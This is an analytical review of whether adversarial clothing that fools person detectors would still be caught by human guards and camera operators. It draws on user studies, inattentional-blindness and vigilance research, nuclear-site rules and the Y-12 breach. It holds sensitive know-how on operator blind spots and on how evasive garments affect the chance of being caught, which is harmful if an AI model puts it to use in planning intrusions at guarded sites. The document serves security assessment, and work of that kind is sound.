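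Ratings also depend on the object the picture appears on. In a side experiment, the team asked 14 people which of ten pictures looked most natural, and they favoured a flower, a bird and a cat. Another 14 people judged which picture would look most natural on a car, and they favoured a cat, a dog and the cartoon character Pikachu. Pikachu may have done well because people do put cartoon characters on cars. Context presumably matters for clothes too, so a rating of a patch on a blank background is a poor guide to how natural it would look on a shirt.

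It is also unclear how well results from a simulator apply to real objects. Li and colleagues trained software to predict people's ratings of the simulated cars. Its ranking of the pictures correlated with people's ranking at 0.75, where 1 would be a perfect match. They then stuck printed patterns on a toy car, took 504 photographs and collected new ratings. For these photographs, the correlation fell to 0.43. The software had evidently learned to use some cues that predict ratings only in the simulator.

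### Natural compared with what?

A simpler design uses a yes-or-no question. Duan, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Camouflage*, introduced AdvCam, which disguises an attack as something like stains or snow on a road sign. They showed altered photographs one at a time to 130 people online, who judged whether each was "natural and realistic". People chose "natural" 80.7% of the time for AdvCam, 77.3% for faint noise spread over the object, and 19.0% for an earlier patch with no limits on its appearance.

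The difference between 19.0% and 80.7% is far too large to be chance. The 80.7% is harder to interpret because Duan and colleagues report no figure for unaltered photographs. If people called those natural 82% of the time, AdvCam pictures would look almost as natural as unaltered ones, but if the figure was 99%, people were noticing something wrong with many AdvCam pictures.

The car study did include unaltered pictures, which scored 3.93 against AdvCam's 2.44. This is compatible with the result of Duan and colleagues' own test, where they based each disguise on another photograph of the same kind of object, which should blend in better than a cartoon character on a car door. They also demonstrated an adversarial Pikachu logo on a T-shirt, but they asked people only about digitally altered photographs.

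*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard procedure for such tests, for digital attacks that recolour or redraw a photograph. Participants first pass a colour-vision test and show that they understand the task. They then rate 50 real and 50 altered photographs from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real), with six extra items to check their attention.

The procedure also changes what counts as success. An ordinary statistical test looks for a difference between real and altered pictures. A small, careless survey will often fail to find one, and a designer may then conclude that people can't tell the pictures apart. *SCOOTER* uses an equivalence test, which puts the burden of proof on the designer. If μ_real and μ_altered are the average ratings, the data have to show that

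−0.2 ≤ μ_real − μ_altered ≤ 0.2

An inconclusive result counts as a failure. In the AdvCaT survey, the computed print scored only slightly below ordinary camouflage. Even if that gap could be due to chance, this wouldn't prove that the two look equally natural, and nobody has run an equivalence test on them.

Fazlija and colleagues tried the procedure on six attacks with 346 participants, and all six attacks failed it. AdvPP came closest, but its gap of 1.11 points was more than five times the permitted margin, and only 8% of its pictures fooled the image classifier. People rated the pictures from another attack, NCF, the most obviously altered, though 92% of them fooled the classifier. Yet eight automated measures of picture quality, taken together, ranked NCF first. Conclusions based on software instead of human judges, like those of the *DiffPatch* team, therefore call for caution.

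The study also found that ratings depend on what else people see. Real photographs averaged between 0.92 and 1.03 when mixed with the four most obvious attacks, but only 0.72 and 0.59 when mixed with the two most convincing ones. Participants in those two tests also took longer, apparently because they had begun to doubt every picture. The 2021 dog patches appeared beside different pictures in each survey, which may partly explain why their scores varied so much.

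In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija and colleagues excluded 25 people who failed the attention checks. That makes sense for measuring the quality of a picture, but it makes the results less useful for a guarded site, where inattention is one of the main concerns.

### When people know there is something to find

Other teams asked people to find the attack. Luo, Bai and Zhao (2020), in *Generating Adversarial yet Inconspicuous Patches with a Single Image*, made patches that match the part of a photograph they cover. They collected 102 answer sheets on which people marked the pictures that seemed to contain a synthetic patch. People marked 93.63% of the pictures with a well-known 2017 patch from Google and 36.96% of the pictures with the matching patches.

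They also marked 12.15% of the pictures that had no patch. Some of the correct answers must therefore have been lucky guesses. Suppose people always mark a patch they really see, and otherwise mark a picture as often as they mark a clean one. If h is the share of patched pictures they mark and f is the share of clean ones, the share they really see is

p = (h − f) / (1 − f)

For the new patches, the correction gives (0.3696 − 0.1215) / (1 − 0.1215), or about 28%. For the 2017 patch, it gives about 93%, almost the same as its raw figure. If the assumption behind the correction holds, the new patches may have been harder to see than their raw figure suggests.

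The test also included PS-GAN, a 2019 method. It is one of the 13 methods in Li and colleagues' table that were claimed to look natural but have no evaluation listed. People marked 89.90% of its pictures.

A participant who makes a false report on an answer sheet faces no consequences. If a guard stopped 12.15% of 1,000 employees arriving in the morning, about 120 people would be late for work. A real guard has to be much more reluctant to act, and so would probably miss more genuine cases. The method used by Luo and colleagues would also be difficult to apply to clothing, because a patch that matches one spot in a photograph would stop matching once the wearer moved.

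Side-by-side comparison makes the observer's task easier still. In *IAP* (2025), 28 people with a background in machine learning saw pairs of pictures, one altered and one clean. They picked out the altered picture 94.5% of the time for an older kind of patch and 4.2% for the new one. Changes this subtle are unlikely to work on cloth because, as Duan and colleagues point out, cameras in real scenes don't pick up very small changes, so physical attacks need large ones.

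A few participants decided that both pictures in a pair were adversarial, although one was always clean. *IAP* attributes this to "accumulated suspicion over repeated comparisons", meaning that the test itself had made them suspicious of clean pictures.

In *Hide and Seek*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) studied 20 digital attacks using more than 1,500 responses. They asked separately whether people could see a difference between an altered picture and its original, and whether people who saw only the altered picture could tell that it was malicious. Most of the attacks were visible. The second question is closer to a guard's situation, since a guard never sees the same intruder in a plain shirt for comparison.

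### When nobody has told them to look

The best evidence on whether people notice something they haven't been told to look for comes from a survey in *FlyTrap* (2025) about an umbrella with an adversarial pattern. Two hundred people watched a video of a crowd on a dry, overcast day, in which one person was holding an umbrella. They were asked only afterwards whether they had noticed anyone with an umbrella and how they felt about it.

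Of the 200 people, 116 (58%) had not noticed the person with the umbrella, 65 had noticed but paid little attention, and 19 had paid special attention. The most common reason people gave for noticing was that nobody else had an umbrella, so a plain black umbrella could have drawn notice too.

The paper doesn't say whether the umbrella in the video carried the adversarial pattern, so the 58% figure can't show that people overlook such patterns. It does show that people can miss an out-of-place object when they have no reason to look for it. The question may also have inflated the number who reported seeing the umbrella, since some people will say they saw one once somebody mentions it.

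The survey then showed the patterned umbrella with eight ordinary ones from shops and asked separately which was the most eye-catching and which was the most suspicious. The patterned umbrella tied for third place as the most eye-catching, but only 10 of the 200 people called it the most suspicious, and only three thought someone might use it for something illegal. Most of the ten found the pattern unusual. People evidently treated "eye-catching" and "suspicious" as different things.

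*FlyTrap* also claims that the other 95% didn't find the umbrella suspicious, but the survey can't support that. Participants had to pick the *most* suspicious umbrella, so someone who chose another one may also have had doubts about this one. They also had nothing to protect, and an umbrella that seems harmless in a street might seem less so to someone guarding a fence, particularly if the person holding the umbrella has already crossed the fence.

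### The people nobody has tested

No research preprint from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested how guards or camera operators judge adversarial clothing, though a company or government may have run such a test without publishing it. Recent papers on garments mention volunteers and ethics approval, but the volunteers wore the clothes. In *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (2026), five people put on the outfits or held a patch in front of cameras at distances of 2 to 15 metres. Zhang and colleagues recruited two people in 2025 for the same purpose. Both teams recorded the detectors' output but didn't report how a person watching the footage would have judged the volunteers.

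The studies that questioned observers used students, online workers and machine-learning specialists. Guards might do better because they know their site and who belongs there, or worse because they have seen many harmless oddities and learned to ignore them. These studies don't show which effect is larger.

The pictures were also easier to judge than surveillance footage. Apart from the umbrella video, they were stills, and people looked at one or two at a time instead of a bank of live screens.

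The experiments were also much shorter than a guard's shift, which lasts for hours. The car raters finished within 35 minutes, with a rest after every 40 pictures, and the *SCOOTER* participants took about 20 minutes. Attacks appeared in five out of every seven car pictures and in half of the main *SCOOTER* pictures, whereas a guard might never meet one in an entire career. The participants therefore expected attacks in a way that a guard would not.

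None of these studies showed a wearer among colleagues in a site's normal work clothes, either. The umbrella survey suggests that this setting could matter more than the pattern. For example, a garish high-visibility jacket could pass without comment on a construction site.

A better test would use real operators doing their normal work. The researchers could add a few clips to the usual footage, some of a person in an adversarial outfit and others of the same person in the site's normal clothes. Other clips should show an equally loud shirt with a harmless pattern, which would serve the same purpose as the painted car. The researchers would not tell the operators what to look for, and would count how often they reported each type of clip.

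## The pirate on the camera: what operators notice and miss

The closest thing to such a test used a pirate costume instead of an adversarial shirt. In *Pirate Stealth or Inattentional Blindness?*, Näsholm, Rohlfing and Sauer (2014) showed surveillance footage to soldiers whose duties include monitoring cameras, and to students and university staff who had never done so. None of them knew that someone unexpected would walk through the picture.

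### A quarrel in an alley

Participants imagined they were responsible for the security of an outdoor area. Each watched one clip on a single screen and described aloud anything threatening or suspicious, as if to a colleague on the ground. In the clip, a woman arrives in an alley with a bicycle, three other people join her, and they start pushing one another. She then appears to make a drug deal with two of them while the third steals her bicycle.

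About 30 seconds into this scene, another woman appeared in the background for nine seconds. In one version, she put a parcel on the ground, looked straight into the camera and left. In the other, the same woman wore a pirate hat and an eye patch, had a parrot on her shoulder, and also looked into the camera before leaving. The team considered the pirate irrelevant to the task but the parcel relevant, because camera operators often look out for abandoned packages.

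The quarrel came at the end of a clip that lasted either about 2 or about 43 minutes. The long clip began with quiet footage of the alley, in which 17 people walked past. Participants then answered increasingly detailed questions about what they had seen. They counted as having noticed the woman only if they described her correctly.

Of the 171 participants, 66% missed her.

| Participants | Missed the parcel | Missed the pirate |
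|---|---|---|
| 84 soldiers | 61% | 76% |
| 87 novices | 50% | 81% |
| Short clip | 58% | 72% |
| Long clip | 52% | 85% |
| Everyone | 55% | 79% |

The gap between the parcel and the pirate is too large to be chance. Experience and clip length made no significant difference. Across the two versions, about 68% of the soldiers and 65% of the novices missed the woman. With groups of this size, the margin of error on that difference is about 14 points either way, so the team could have missed a modest benefit from experience. The soldiers had also averaged only about 250 hours of monitoring, by the team's conservative estimate, and watching military sites may not be good practice for watching an alley.

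### When a vague answer counts

Some participants saw somebody in the background but got the details wrong, including one who described a man with a saxophone. When the team accepted any mention of a background figure, the share who missed the pirate fell from 79% to 54%, and the share who missed the parcel version from 55% to 24%.

So about a quarter of the people in the pirate version noticed a figure without recognising a pirate. Noticing a figure is enough to act on in a place where nobody should be, but not in a busy place, where she looks like any other passer-by if the operator misses the costume.

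Näsholm and colleagues also scored what people said while they watched. 11% correctly described the pirate aloud, and 30% the woman with the parcel. When any mention of a background figure counted, the rates were 40% and 46%, a difference small enough to be chance. The woman's advantage over the pirate shows up in three of the four ways of scoring the experiment.

Spoken reports are arguably the best guide for a guarded site, since an operator who sees an intruder and says nothing can't send anyone to stop them. But the reports may understate what participants saw. Participants were busy describing the quarrel, and some may have seen the pirate and decided she was no threat.

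### From a costume to a printed shirt

The woman was easy to see for anyone looking for her. In a pilot test, the team told 20 people to look for either the pirate or the woman with the parcel, and all 20 found her. The failures in the main experiment were therefore due to inattentional blindness, not poor picture quality.

The effect is well established. Näsholm and colleagues modelled their test on a 1999 experiment by Simons and Chabris, in which people counted the passes in a basketball video. In that experiment, 56% of viewers missed a person in a gorilla suit and 35% missed a woman with an umbrella. In a 2013 study, 83% of radiologists searching chest scans for signs of disease did not report a picture of a gorilla. Most viewers in the *FlyTrap* survey missed the umbrella even with no set task to distract them.

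These results undermine the assumption that a flamboyant intruder will be caught because of how they look, but they don't show that flamboyant clothing is safe for an intruder. The pirate had to compete for attention with a fight, a drug deal and a theft, whereas someone crossing an empty yard has no such competition. The experiment also used only one costume and no adversarial pattern.

It also lacked a version in which the woman walked through in ordinary clothes, so we can't tell whether the costume made her easier or harder to notice. The woman with the parcel isn't a substitute, because she bent down and left something behind. Näsholm and colleagues doubt that this movement explains the whole gap, since Simons and Chabris found that 50% of viewers noticed the gorilla when it stopped to thump its chest and 42% when it only walked through.

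Contrast with other people's clothes may not help operators notice a shirt either. In the basketball experiment, people watching the team in white were less likely to notice the dark gorilla, presumably because they were ignoring everything dark. An operator following people in dark work clothes could miss a bright shirt more easily for the same reason. Nobody has tested this with adversarial clothing, and a bright shirt might equally attract attention.

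The operator's knowledge probably matters more than the clothing's colour. An abandoned parcel looks ordinary, but people have learned that it may contain a bomb. A garish shirt can serve as a similar warning only to an operator who has heard of adversarial clothing.

Clothes already affect whom operators watch. In *See no evil*, a review of research on camera monitoring, Hodgetts, Vachon and colleagues report that operators often pick out young men, particularly those in hooded sweatshirts, baseball caps or puffer jackets. These clothes are ordinary, but operators associate them with crime. They also warn that an operator who watches a youth in a hooded sweatshirt for a long time may miss something more serious on another screen.

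Hodgetts and colleagues also give the example of Fathers 4 Justice campaigners, who got past security at Buckingham Palace and other London landmarks in superhero costumes, as a case of inattentional blindness. The example is weak evidence by itself, because the campaigners could also have succeeded if nobody was watching the cameras or if the guards responded too slowly.

### Where operators look

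Participants in the pirate experiment watched one screen with a sharp colour picture. Real control rooms have many more screens, and the operator may not be looking at the right one.

Stainer, Scott-Brown and Tatler (2013), in *Looking for trouble*, recorded the eye movements of two operators in a police control room in Dundee, Scotland. The room received pictures from about 100 cameras and displayed them on a wall of 47 monitors. Each operator also had a "spot monitor" on the desk, which could show any one camera's picture at full size. The team recorded each operator for 15 minutes on a morning, an afternoon and a night shift.

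Both operators spent more than 90% of every session looking at the spot monitor. One of them never looked at the wall during the morning and night sessions. Neither operator looked at the wall for more than about 8% of a session, or 75 seconds in 15 minutes.

The two operators in Dundee used their knowledge of where trouble was likely to decide which cameras to watch, so they watched nightclubs at night and seldom in mid-morning. If an operator chose among 100 cameras at random, the chance that the spot monitor was showing an intruder's camera at any given moment would be 1%. The chance is much higher when the intruder is somewhere the operator expects trouble, whatever the intruder is wearing.

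Two people in one control room can't represent all operators. An eye tracker also records only where someone looks directly, but sudden movement or a bright colour at the edge of vision can still attract attention. Even so, the study shows that a picture can be on the wall without anybody watching it.

Long experience changes how people look at a scene. According to the Psychonomic Society's *The difference of 10,000 hours*, Peng and colleagues (2024) tracked the eyes of operators who averaged about 10,000 hours of experience, roughly 40 times as much as the soldiers in the pirate experiment. The operators and a group of novices watched 36 street videos showing fights, confrontations, play or nothing remarkable.

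The experts agreed more with one another about what to look at than novices did. They also paid more attention to basic visual features, which in this study included brightness, colour and motion. A computer program could tell experts from novices by their eye movements, and attention to motion was the most useful clue. An experienced operator might therefore notice an intruder by their movement, even if the print on their shirt attracts no attention.

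But the study measured where people looked, not whether they noticed something unexpected, and it wasn't about clothing. Expertise also doesn't help with every part of the job. Stainer and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which untrained people were as good as trained operators at predicting whether the events in a single video would turn violent.

### Rare targets

People also miss things they are searching for, especially when they are rare. Näsholm and colleagues describe a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner in which people searched pictures of simulated luggage for particular targets. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one picture in 10 did, and 30% when one in 100 did.

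One possible reason is that people become more reluctant to report a target when there is rarely one to find. Signal detection theory separates this reluctance from the ability to tell targets from harmless items. It measures ability as

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here H is the share of targets a person reports, F is the share of harmless items they report by mistake, and z converts a share into a position on a bell curve. A share of 50% becomes 0, larger shares become positive, and smaller shares become negative.

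Suppose someone reports 93% of targets and wrongly reports 10% of harmless bags. Their d′ is 1.48 + 1.28, or about 2.8. If they become more reluctant to report, they might report 70% of targets and only 1.3% of harmless bags, which gives 0.52 + 2.23, again about 2.8. The false alarm rates are invented, but the example shows how misses could rise from 7% to 30% without any loss of ability.

Ability and caution need different remedies. Better pictures or training may improve ability, while rewards and penalties can affect caution. *Vigilance* (See, 2014), a review written for people who protect US nuclear sites, includes evidence that people detect more targets when rewards and penalties favour reporting, though they usually raise more false alarms too.

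Caution may not be the only reason people miss rare targets. Hodgetts and colleagues report that people also spend less time examining objects when targets are rare, so they may overlook some targets.

Intruders are much rarer than one in 100. Sentries may stand six-hour watches for weeks without detecting anything significant, according to See. In a study cited by Hodgetts and colleagues, 24-hour monitoring of 11 cameras on a college campus found no incidents in three weeks. The miss rate in such jobs could well exceed 30%, but the luggage experiment didn't test targets that rare.

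Live video also gives viewers less control than luggage images do. Speed, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *Determining the Optimal Time on X-ray Analysis for Transportation Security Officers*, distinguish between searching a scene the viewer controls and watching a changing scene the viewer doesn't. A person searching a still picture can take longer over a doubtful object, but a camera operator may have only a few seconds before an intruder walks out of view.

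### The 20-minute claim

People in the security business often say that an operator's attention fails after 20 minutes. *Surveillance is fun*, a 2005 article on Military.com, gives a "watcher's rule of thumb" that one person can watch six to eight screens for about 20 minutes.

*The Human Ceiling*, published by the security company Ambient.ai, makes the stronger claim that detection falls "below acceptable levels" after about 20 minutes. It attributes this to Norman Mackworth's research in the 1940s and to a 1999 guide from Sandia National Laboratories and the US National Institute of Justice. The guide, *The Appropriate and Effective Use of Security Technologies in U.S. Schools* (Green, 1999), offers advice to schools and police. Mackworth's work was an experiment, so it is the better place to check the 20-minute figure.

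Mackworth began this research after British radar observers on wartime patrols increasingly missed signs of enemy submarines. As See describes the test, people spent two hours watching a pointer that moved one step each second around a blank clock face. They had to press a key when it occasionally jumped twice as far as usual. They detected far fewer jumps in the second half-hour than in the first, and the number then fell more slowly. A comparison of half-hours can't show that anything in particular happened at 20 minutes.

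The 20-minute figure looks more like a finding from Teichner's 1974 review, which See also cites. The review found that the decline is typically complete after 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of it in the first 15. So 20 minutes is roughly when performance may stop getting worse, not when it collapses. If detection started at 90% and settled at 70%, it would already be at 80% or lower after 15 minutes.

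Studies of more realistic work have had mixed results. In one, researchers added simulated aircraft to the live display that military operators used to monitor Canadian airspace. According to See, performance did not decline overall with time, but it did fall during the midnight shift. In a simulated air traffic task described by the FAA, the US aviation regulator, people became slower to notice aircraft at the same altitude and missed more of them, but they did not get worse at noticing changes that were easier to see. A later FAA study attributed the decline to brief lapses in attention, not general fatigue.

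A loud shirt that is large and clear on the screen might therefore stay noticeable for longer than a subtle sign of trouble. In the pirate experiment, people who watched for 43 minutes did no worse overall than those who watched for 2 minutes. But the long clip ended with a quarrel, which may have revived their attention, so the result doesn't show that they were alert during the quiet part.

Donald and Donald (2014), in *Task disengagement and implications for vigilance performance in CCTV surveillance*, asked 42 camera operators and 31 novices to watch 90 minutes of industrial security footage and looked for signs that they had stopped concentrating. Almost a quarter disengaged during the first 30 minutes, while a third showed no signs of disengaging. Most people alternated between concentrating and drifting off.

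See gives more detail from an earlier report on what appear to be the same 42 operators. They were looking for four kinds of behaviour, such as picking up a small object or kicking one somewhere else. About 23% lost concentration in the first half-hour, 60% in the second and 50% in the third. Attention became a problem well before the end, but not for everyone at the same time.

People who disengaged also detected fewer incidents. Disengaging may not have caused the misses, since people who found the task difficult might both miss more and give up more often. Still, the link suggests that a supervisor could learn something by watching how operators behave, instead of relying on how long they have been watching the screens.

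### Telling operators what to look for

The pirate experiment's pilot test may overstate how well this remedy works. All 20 people who knew what to look for saw the target, but even if the true detection rate were only 86%, there would be about a 5% chance of that result. They also had one short clip to watch and one target to find, while an operator has to watch for many kinds of trouble at once.

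Preparing people for one threat may also make them worse at noticing others. Hodgetts and colleagues suggest, for example, that operators who expect fights between rival fans after a match might become less sensitive to pickpockets or a fire. They present this as a prediction to test, based on a model in which noticing an event depends on how much it stands out, how likely it seems, how important it is and how much effort it takes to look. The result fits this model, because the pirate stood out but seemed very unlikely and had little to do with the task.

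Some control rooms give operators instructions that are too vague to help. Hodgetts and colleagues cite operators whose only guidance was to "do surveillance" or "look out for incidents". People search less efficiently when they have less detail about the target, so a briefing with pictures of adversarial clothing would probably work better than a general request to watch for odd clothes.

A briefing that showed only garish prints, though, could encourage operators to overlook someone in an adversarial camouflage print or in plain clothes. British training for camera operators instead emphasises knowing the site well and noticing behaviour that doesn't fit. *Optimising CCTV footage review* (Hillstrom, Hope and Nee, 2008) similarly recommends training people who review recordings to keep a flexible mindset. Both ideas are sensible, but neither source tests them on adversarial clothing.

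### Putting test images into live video

Airport X-ray machines sometimes add a fake weapon to the image of a real bag, which keeps screeners alert and makes targets less rare. *CCTV*, a paper in Security Journal, tested a similar method on video. Seventy-three people watched 90 minutes of footage from an industrial plant. One group saw the ordinary footage, another saw it with generic graphic objects added, and a third saw it with objects more closely related to the behaviour they were looking for.

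The added objects seemed to improve alertness, but the effect wasn't statistically significant. With only about 24 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The number of participants and the length and type of footage match those in the disengagement study by Donald and Donald, so the two papers may describe the same sessions and shouldn't count as independent evidence.

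The paper attributes the weak result partly to differences between cameras and baggage screening. A fake weapon in a baggage scan only has to look right in one still image, while a convincing fake intruder would have to walk through the scene, pass behind objects and perhaps appear on the next camera too. Operators who are shown an obviously artificial graphic may also learn to look for graphics.

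Test images are better justified as a way of measuring performance. The airspace study showed that researchers can add realistic targets to a live display and count how many the operators find. Hillstrom and colleagues recommend a similar check for people who review recordings, using footage made for the purpose. A site could use either method to measure how often its own staff notice unusual clothing, as long as nobody confuses a test with a real intruder.

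### Fewer screens and shorter spells

Detection generally gets worse as people watch more screens, but the reported figures differ on where the decline starts. In a 1973 prison study described by Stainer and colleagues, people detected 83% of suspicious events with four monitors, 84% with nine and 64% with 16. The IAHSS Foundation, a hospital security organisation, cites detection rates of 85% with one monitor, 74% with four, 58% with six and 53% with nine.

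What is on the screens probably explains part of the disagreement. Hodgetts and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment in which people detected targets less well when there was more visual information, whether in one scene or across several. People also noticed important targets more often than unimportant ones, and this advantage grew with the number of scenes. A strange shirt that seems irrelevant may therefore become even easier to miss as an operator's workload increases.

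A limit of nine screens might be reasonable for empty corridors but far too high for a crowded entrance. It would also do little for operators like those in Dundee, who hardly looked at the wall. Covering more cameras at once would require more people at spot monitors. *See* includes evidence that pairs of observers detect more targets than single observers.

The evidence on working hours is also hard to turn into one rule. The IAHSS Foundation quotes a security analyst as saying that industry estimates of how long a person can monitor cameras range from 15 minutes to two hours. US airport screeners were viewing X-ray images for 30 minutes at a time when Speed and colleagues set out to test two-hour sessions. Some camera operators work four 12-hour day shifts, take two days off and then work four 12-hour night shifts.

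There are good reasons to shorten those shifts. Hodgetts and colleagues report that people work least efficiently between about one and seven in the morning, which fits the midnight-shift decline in the airspace study. There is also evidence that rest periods help people stay accurate. But even a rested operator can miss something unexpected while watching something else. In the pirate experiment, 72% of those who saw the two-minute clip missed the pirate.

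## Does odd clothing defeat itself at a guarded site?

The designers of the 2021 dog patches expected attackers in flamboyant patterns to get caught. For that to happen, someone has to look at the wearer, notice the clothes, become suspicious and act in time. If L, N, S and A are the chances of these steps, each given that the earlier ones have happened, the chance that people watching independently of the alarm catch the wearer is

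h = L · N · S · A

A loud pattern can raise N and may raise S. It probably affects L less, since people mostly look where their task or habits take them. It doesn't affect A, which depends on how quickly guards can get there. If someone is looking the right way during 70% of intrusions, h can't exceed 70%, however loud the shirt is. If the other three steps each succeed 95% of the time, h is only 60%.

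N may be the weakest factor, since 79% of people missed the pirate with the right picture in front of them. But N could be much higher in an empty yard.

Odd clothing defeats itself only if the extra attention it draws from people makes up for the alarms its pattern prevents, so even a high h doesn't prove the claim.

### What guards and alarm operators do

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) publishes guidance for countries on protecting nuclear sites. Its *Nuclear Security Recommendations on Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities* (2011) covers how governments should set up and maintain a system of protection. Its *Handbook on the Design of Physical Protection Systems for Nuclear Material* (2021) gives more detail on choosing and combining protective measures. The recommendations are due for an update, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, has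 proposed additions (NTI, 2026).

The US rule for power reactors is more specific. Under *Requirements for physical protection of licensed activities in nuclear power reactors*, published in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, a plant must be able to detect, assess, interdict and neutralise threats. In practice, equipment or a person registers that something has happened, someone works out what caused it, and guards intercept the intruder and end the threat.

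Alarm operators do most of the assessing. The rule requires at least two continuously staffed alarm stations, and both must receive the alarms together with video. The operators must assess every alarm, and the plant can't give them other work that would interfere.

Armed officers patrol even when no alarm has sounded. They periodically check the outdoor parts of the protected area (the fenced part of the plant) and inspect the areas that hold vital equipment. The plant must also send random patrols through places with equipment a saboteur might target.

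Outside the fence, the plant has to keep the land it controls under continuous surveillance, using patrols, video or both. Video provides independent observation only if a person watches it live rather than relying on software to decide when to call someone.

### Testing the claim with numbers

Security engineers often estimate how well an alarm system works by multiplying the chance that a sensor raises the alarm by the chance that the person checking it judges it correctly. Adding independent observation gives

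P = 1 − (1 − d·a)(1 − h)

P is the chance that the site catches the wearer, d is the chance that the person detector raises an alarm at some point during the intrusion, and a is the chance that the operator checking the alarm judges it correctly. The wearer gets through only if the alarm route and the independent observers both fail. The formula also assumes that guards respond in time to any alarm the operator judges correctly.

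All the values in this table are invented.

| Clothing | d | a | h | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clothes | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.3 | 0.93 |
| Loud adversarial garment | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.68 |
| Quieter adversarial garment | 0.4 | 0.95 | 0.3 | 0.57 |

With the loud garment, the alarm route fails in 81% of intrusions and the observers fail in 40%. Both fail in 0.81 × 0.4, or about 32%, so the wearer gets caught in the other 68%.

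In this example, the site catches the loud garment more often than the quieter one, even though the loud one is better at fooling the detector. That supports the designers who wanted less flamboyant patterns. But the site catches someone in ordinary clothes 93% of the time, so the loud garment still helps its wearer. To defeat itself, it would have to satisfy

0.81 × (1 − h) < 0.068

which means that h must exceed about 0.92. Each of the four steps, from looking to acting in time, would have to succeed about 98% of the time.

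Odd clothing might defeat itself at a heavily patrolled site. Suppose an intruder has to pass three observers who work independently, and each would catch 11% of intruders in ordinary clothes and 57% of those in the conspicuous garment. Together, the observers would catch about 30% of intruders in ordinary clothes and 92% of those in the garment. The garment would then just about defeat itself, but only because it made each observer about five times as likely to catch the wearer, and no experiment has shown an effect that large.

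If people see only what the detector flags, odd clothing doesn't help them catch intruders, so h is zero for all three kinds of clothing. The site then catches 90% of intruders in ordinary clothes, 38% in the quieter garment and 19% in the loud one.

### How well the pattern has to work

d matters as much as h, and 0.2 is a favorable assumption for the garment, because it means the detector raises no alarm at any point in 80% of intrusions. *AdvTiles* reports a 97.5% success rate on single images, but even at that rate a garment would evade detection through 100 independent frames only about 8% of the time.

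If that were the true figure for the loud garment, d would be 0.92 and the site would catch the wearer 95% of the time, compared with 93% in ordinary clothes, so the garment would defeat itself. Real frames aren't independent, so the true d is probably lower. With the other values unchanged, the site would catch the wearer equally often in either outfit at a d of about 0.87.

The claim is therefore most likely to be true of patterns that barely work, including those computed against the wrong detector, because the wearer attracts attention while gaining little concealment from the detector. It is much less likely to be true of a pattern that reliably prevents alarms. A site's security staff can't tell which kind they face from how the shirt looks, or from a success rate measured on a detector other than their own.

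### When both routes fail together

The formula assumes that, for a given garment, the alarm route and the observers fail independently, but often they won't. Bad weather can hide an intruder from both cameras and patrols, and a tired or overworked shift may handle alarms badly and watch less carefully.

Suppose conditions are good half the time and poor the other half. In good conditions, the alarm route catches the loud garment 34% of the time and observers catch it 90% of the time. In poor conditions, the figures are 4% and 30%. The averages are still 19% and 60%, as in the table, but the site catches the wearer 63% of the time instead of 68%.

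However the two routes are connected, P is at least the success rate of the better route and at most the sum of the two rates. The site therefore catches someone in the loud garment between 60% and 79% of the time, and someone in ordinary clothes at least 90% of the time. With these values, the loud garment helps its wearer even if the independence assumption is wrong.

The comparison with the quieter garment is less certain. Its range, 38% to 68%, overlaps the loud garment's, so the order could reverse.

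### Empty ground and busy corridors

The values of h also depend on where the wearer is. The US power reactor rule requires an isolation zone, a strip of ground beside the perimeter barrier that staff can see clearly and that sensors and cameras monitor. Nobody should be in it unless work is scheduled there.

Any person in such a zone is an anomaly, so the suspicion step should succeed nearly every time, whatever they wear. A natural-looking pattern might make the wearer slightly harder to notice, but it doesn't make their presence less suspicious. If observers were equally likely to catch wearers of all three kinds of clothing (h = 0.6), the site would catch someone in the quieter garment 75% of the time and someone in the loud one 68% of the time. The quieter garment would then be the worse disguise, because it triggers more alarms and its ordinary look doesn't help the wearer get past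 observers.

Where people are working, a guard can't stop everyone, so clothing becomes one of the clues to who belongs. If the workers wear uniforms or protective clothing, even a camouflage print that people rate as fairly natural could stand out. But a garish shirt might amuse people without worrying them if its wearer is in a group of visitors with badges and an escort.

The rule requires staff to clearly display numbered photo badges inside the protected area, except where safety prevents it. Visitors need badges showing that they require an escort, and the escort must stay with them at all times. A missing badge is therefore a more exact reason for a guard to stop someone than odd clothing, and it applies whatever the person is wearing.

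Another eCFR rule, for sites that hold strategic nuclear material such as plutonium, applies the same idea to activities. It requires current schedules of what staff may do in each defined area, so that guards can recognise unauthorised activity. Even a person in normal work clothes is therefore suspicious if nobody has scheduled work there.

### The hammering at Y-12

Staff can also find an innocent explanation for something that should alarm them. Early on 28 July 2012, three trespassers cut through three fences at the Y-12 National Security Complex in Tennessee and defaced a building that stores highly enriched uranium. Y-12 belongs to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the US Department of Energy (DOE), and doesn't come under the rule for power reactors. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's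 Y-12* (2012) describes what went wrong.

The sensors raised several alarms, and the guards knew about them at once. One officer checked the area with a camera but didn't notice the trespassers, who were visible in the picture as they went through the barriers. Another officer silenced a local alarm without looking outside.

The trespassers then beat on the wall of the building with a hammer. Officers heard the hammering and assumed it was maintenance workers. The first officer to drive to the scene told investigators that he noticed the trespassers only when they walked up to his vehicle and "surrendered".

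The officers said that maintenance workers often turned up in the dark without warning. NNSA questioned this. Officials at the office in charge of the shift told investigators that roofers and repair crews did work early in the morning, but that the guards' employer took part in approving such work. The DOE Office of Inspector General couldn't reconcile the two accounts. Either way, the officers on duty could attribute the noise to maintenance work and had no schedule in mind that ruled it out.

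A senior NNSA official said false alarms may also have made the guards complacent. Broken equipment and poor communication contributed to the break-in too.

The inspector general's report doesn't discuss what the trespassers wore, and nobody used an adversarial pattern, so Y-12 doesn't directly test whether odd clothing defeats itself. It is also a single case that became famous because the defences failed. But each human step failed there, even though the site was well funded. An officer who silences an alarm without looking can't notice a strange shirt. An officer who looks and sees swirling colours might find it harder to believe that the trespassers are a maintenance crew, or might mistake the colours for high-visibility clothing.

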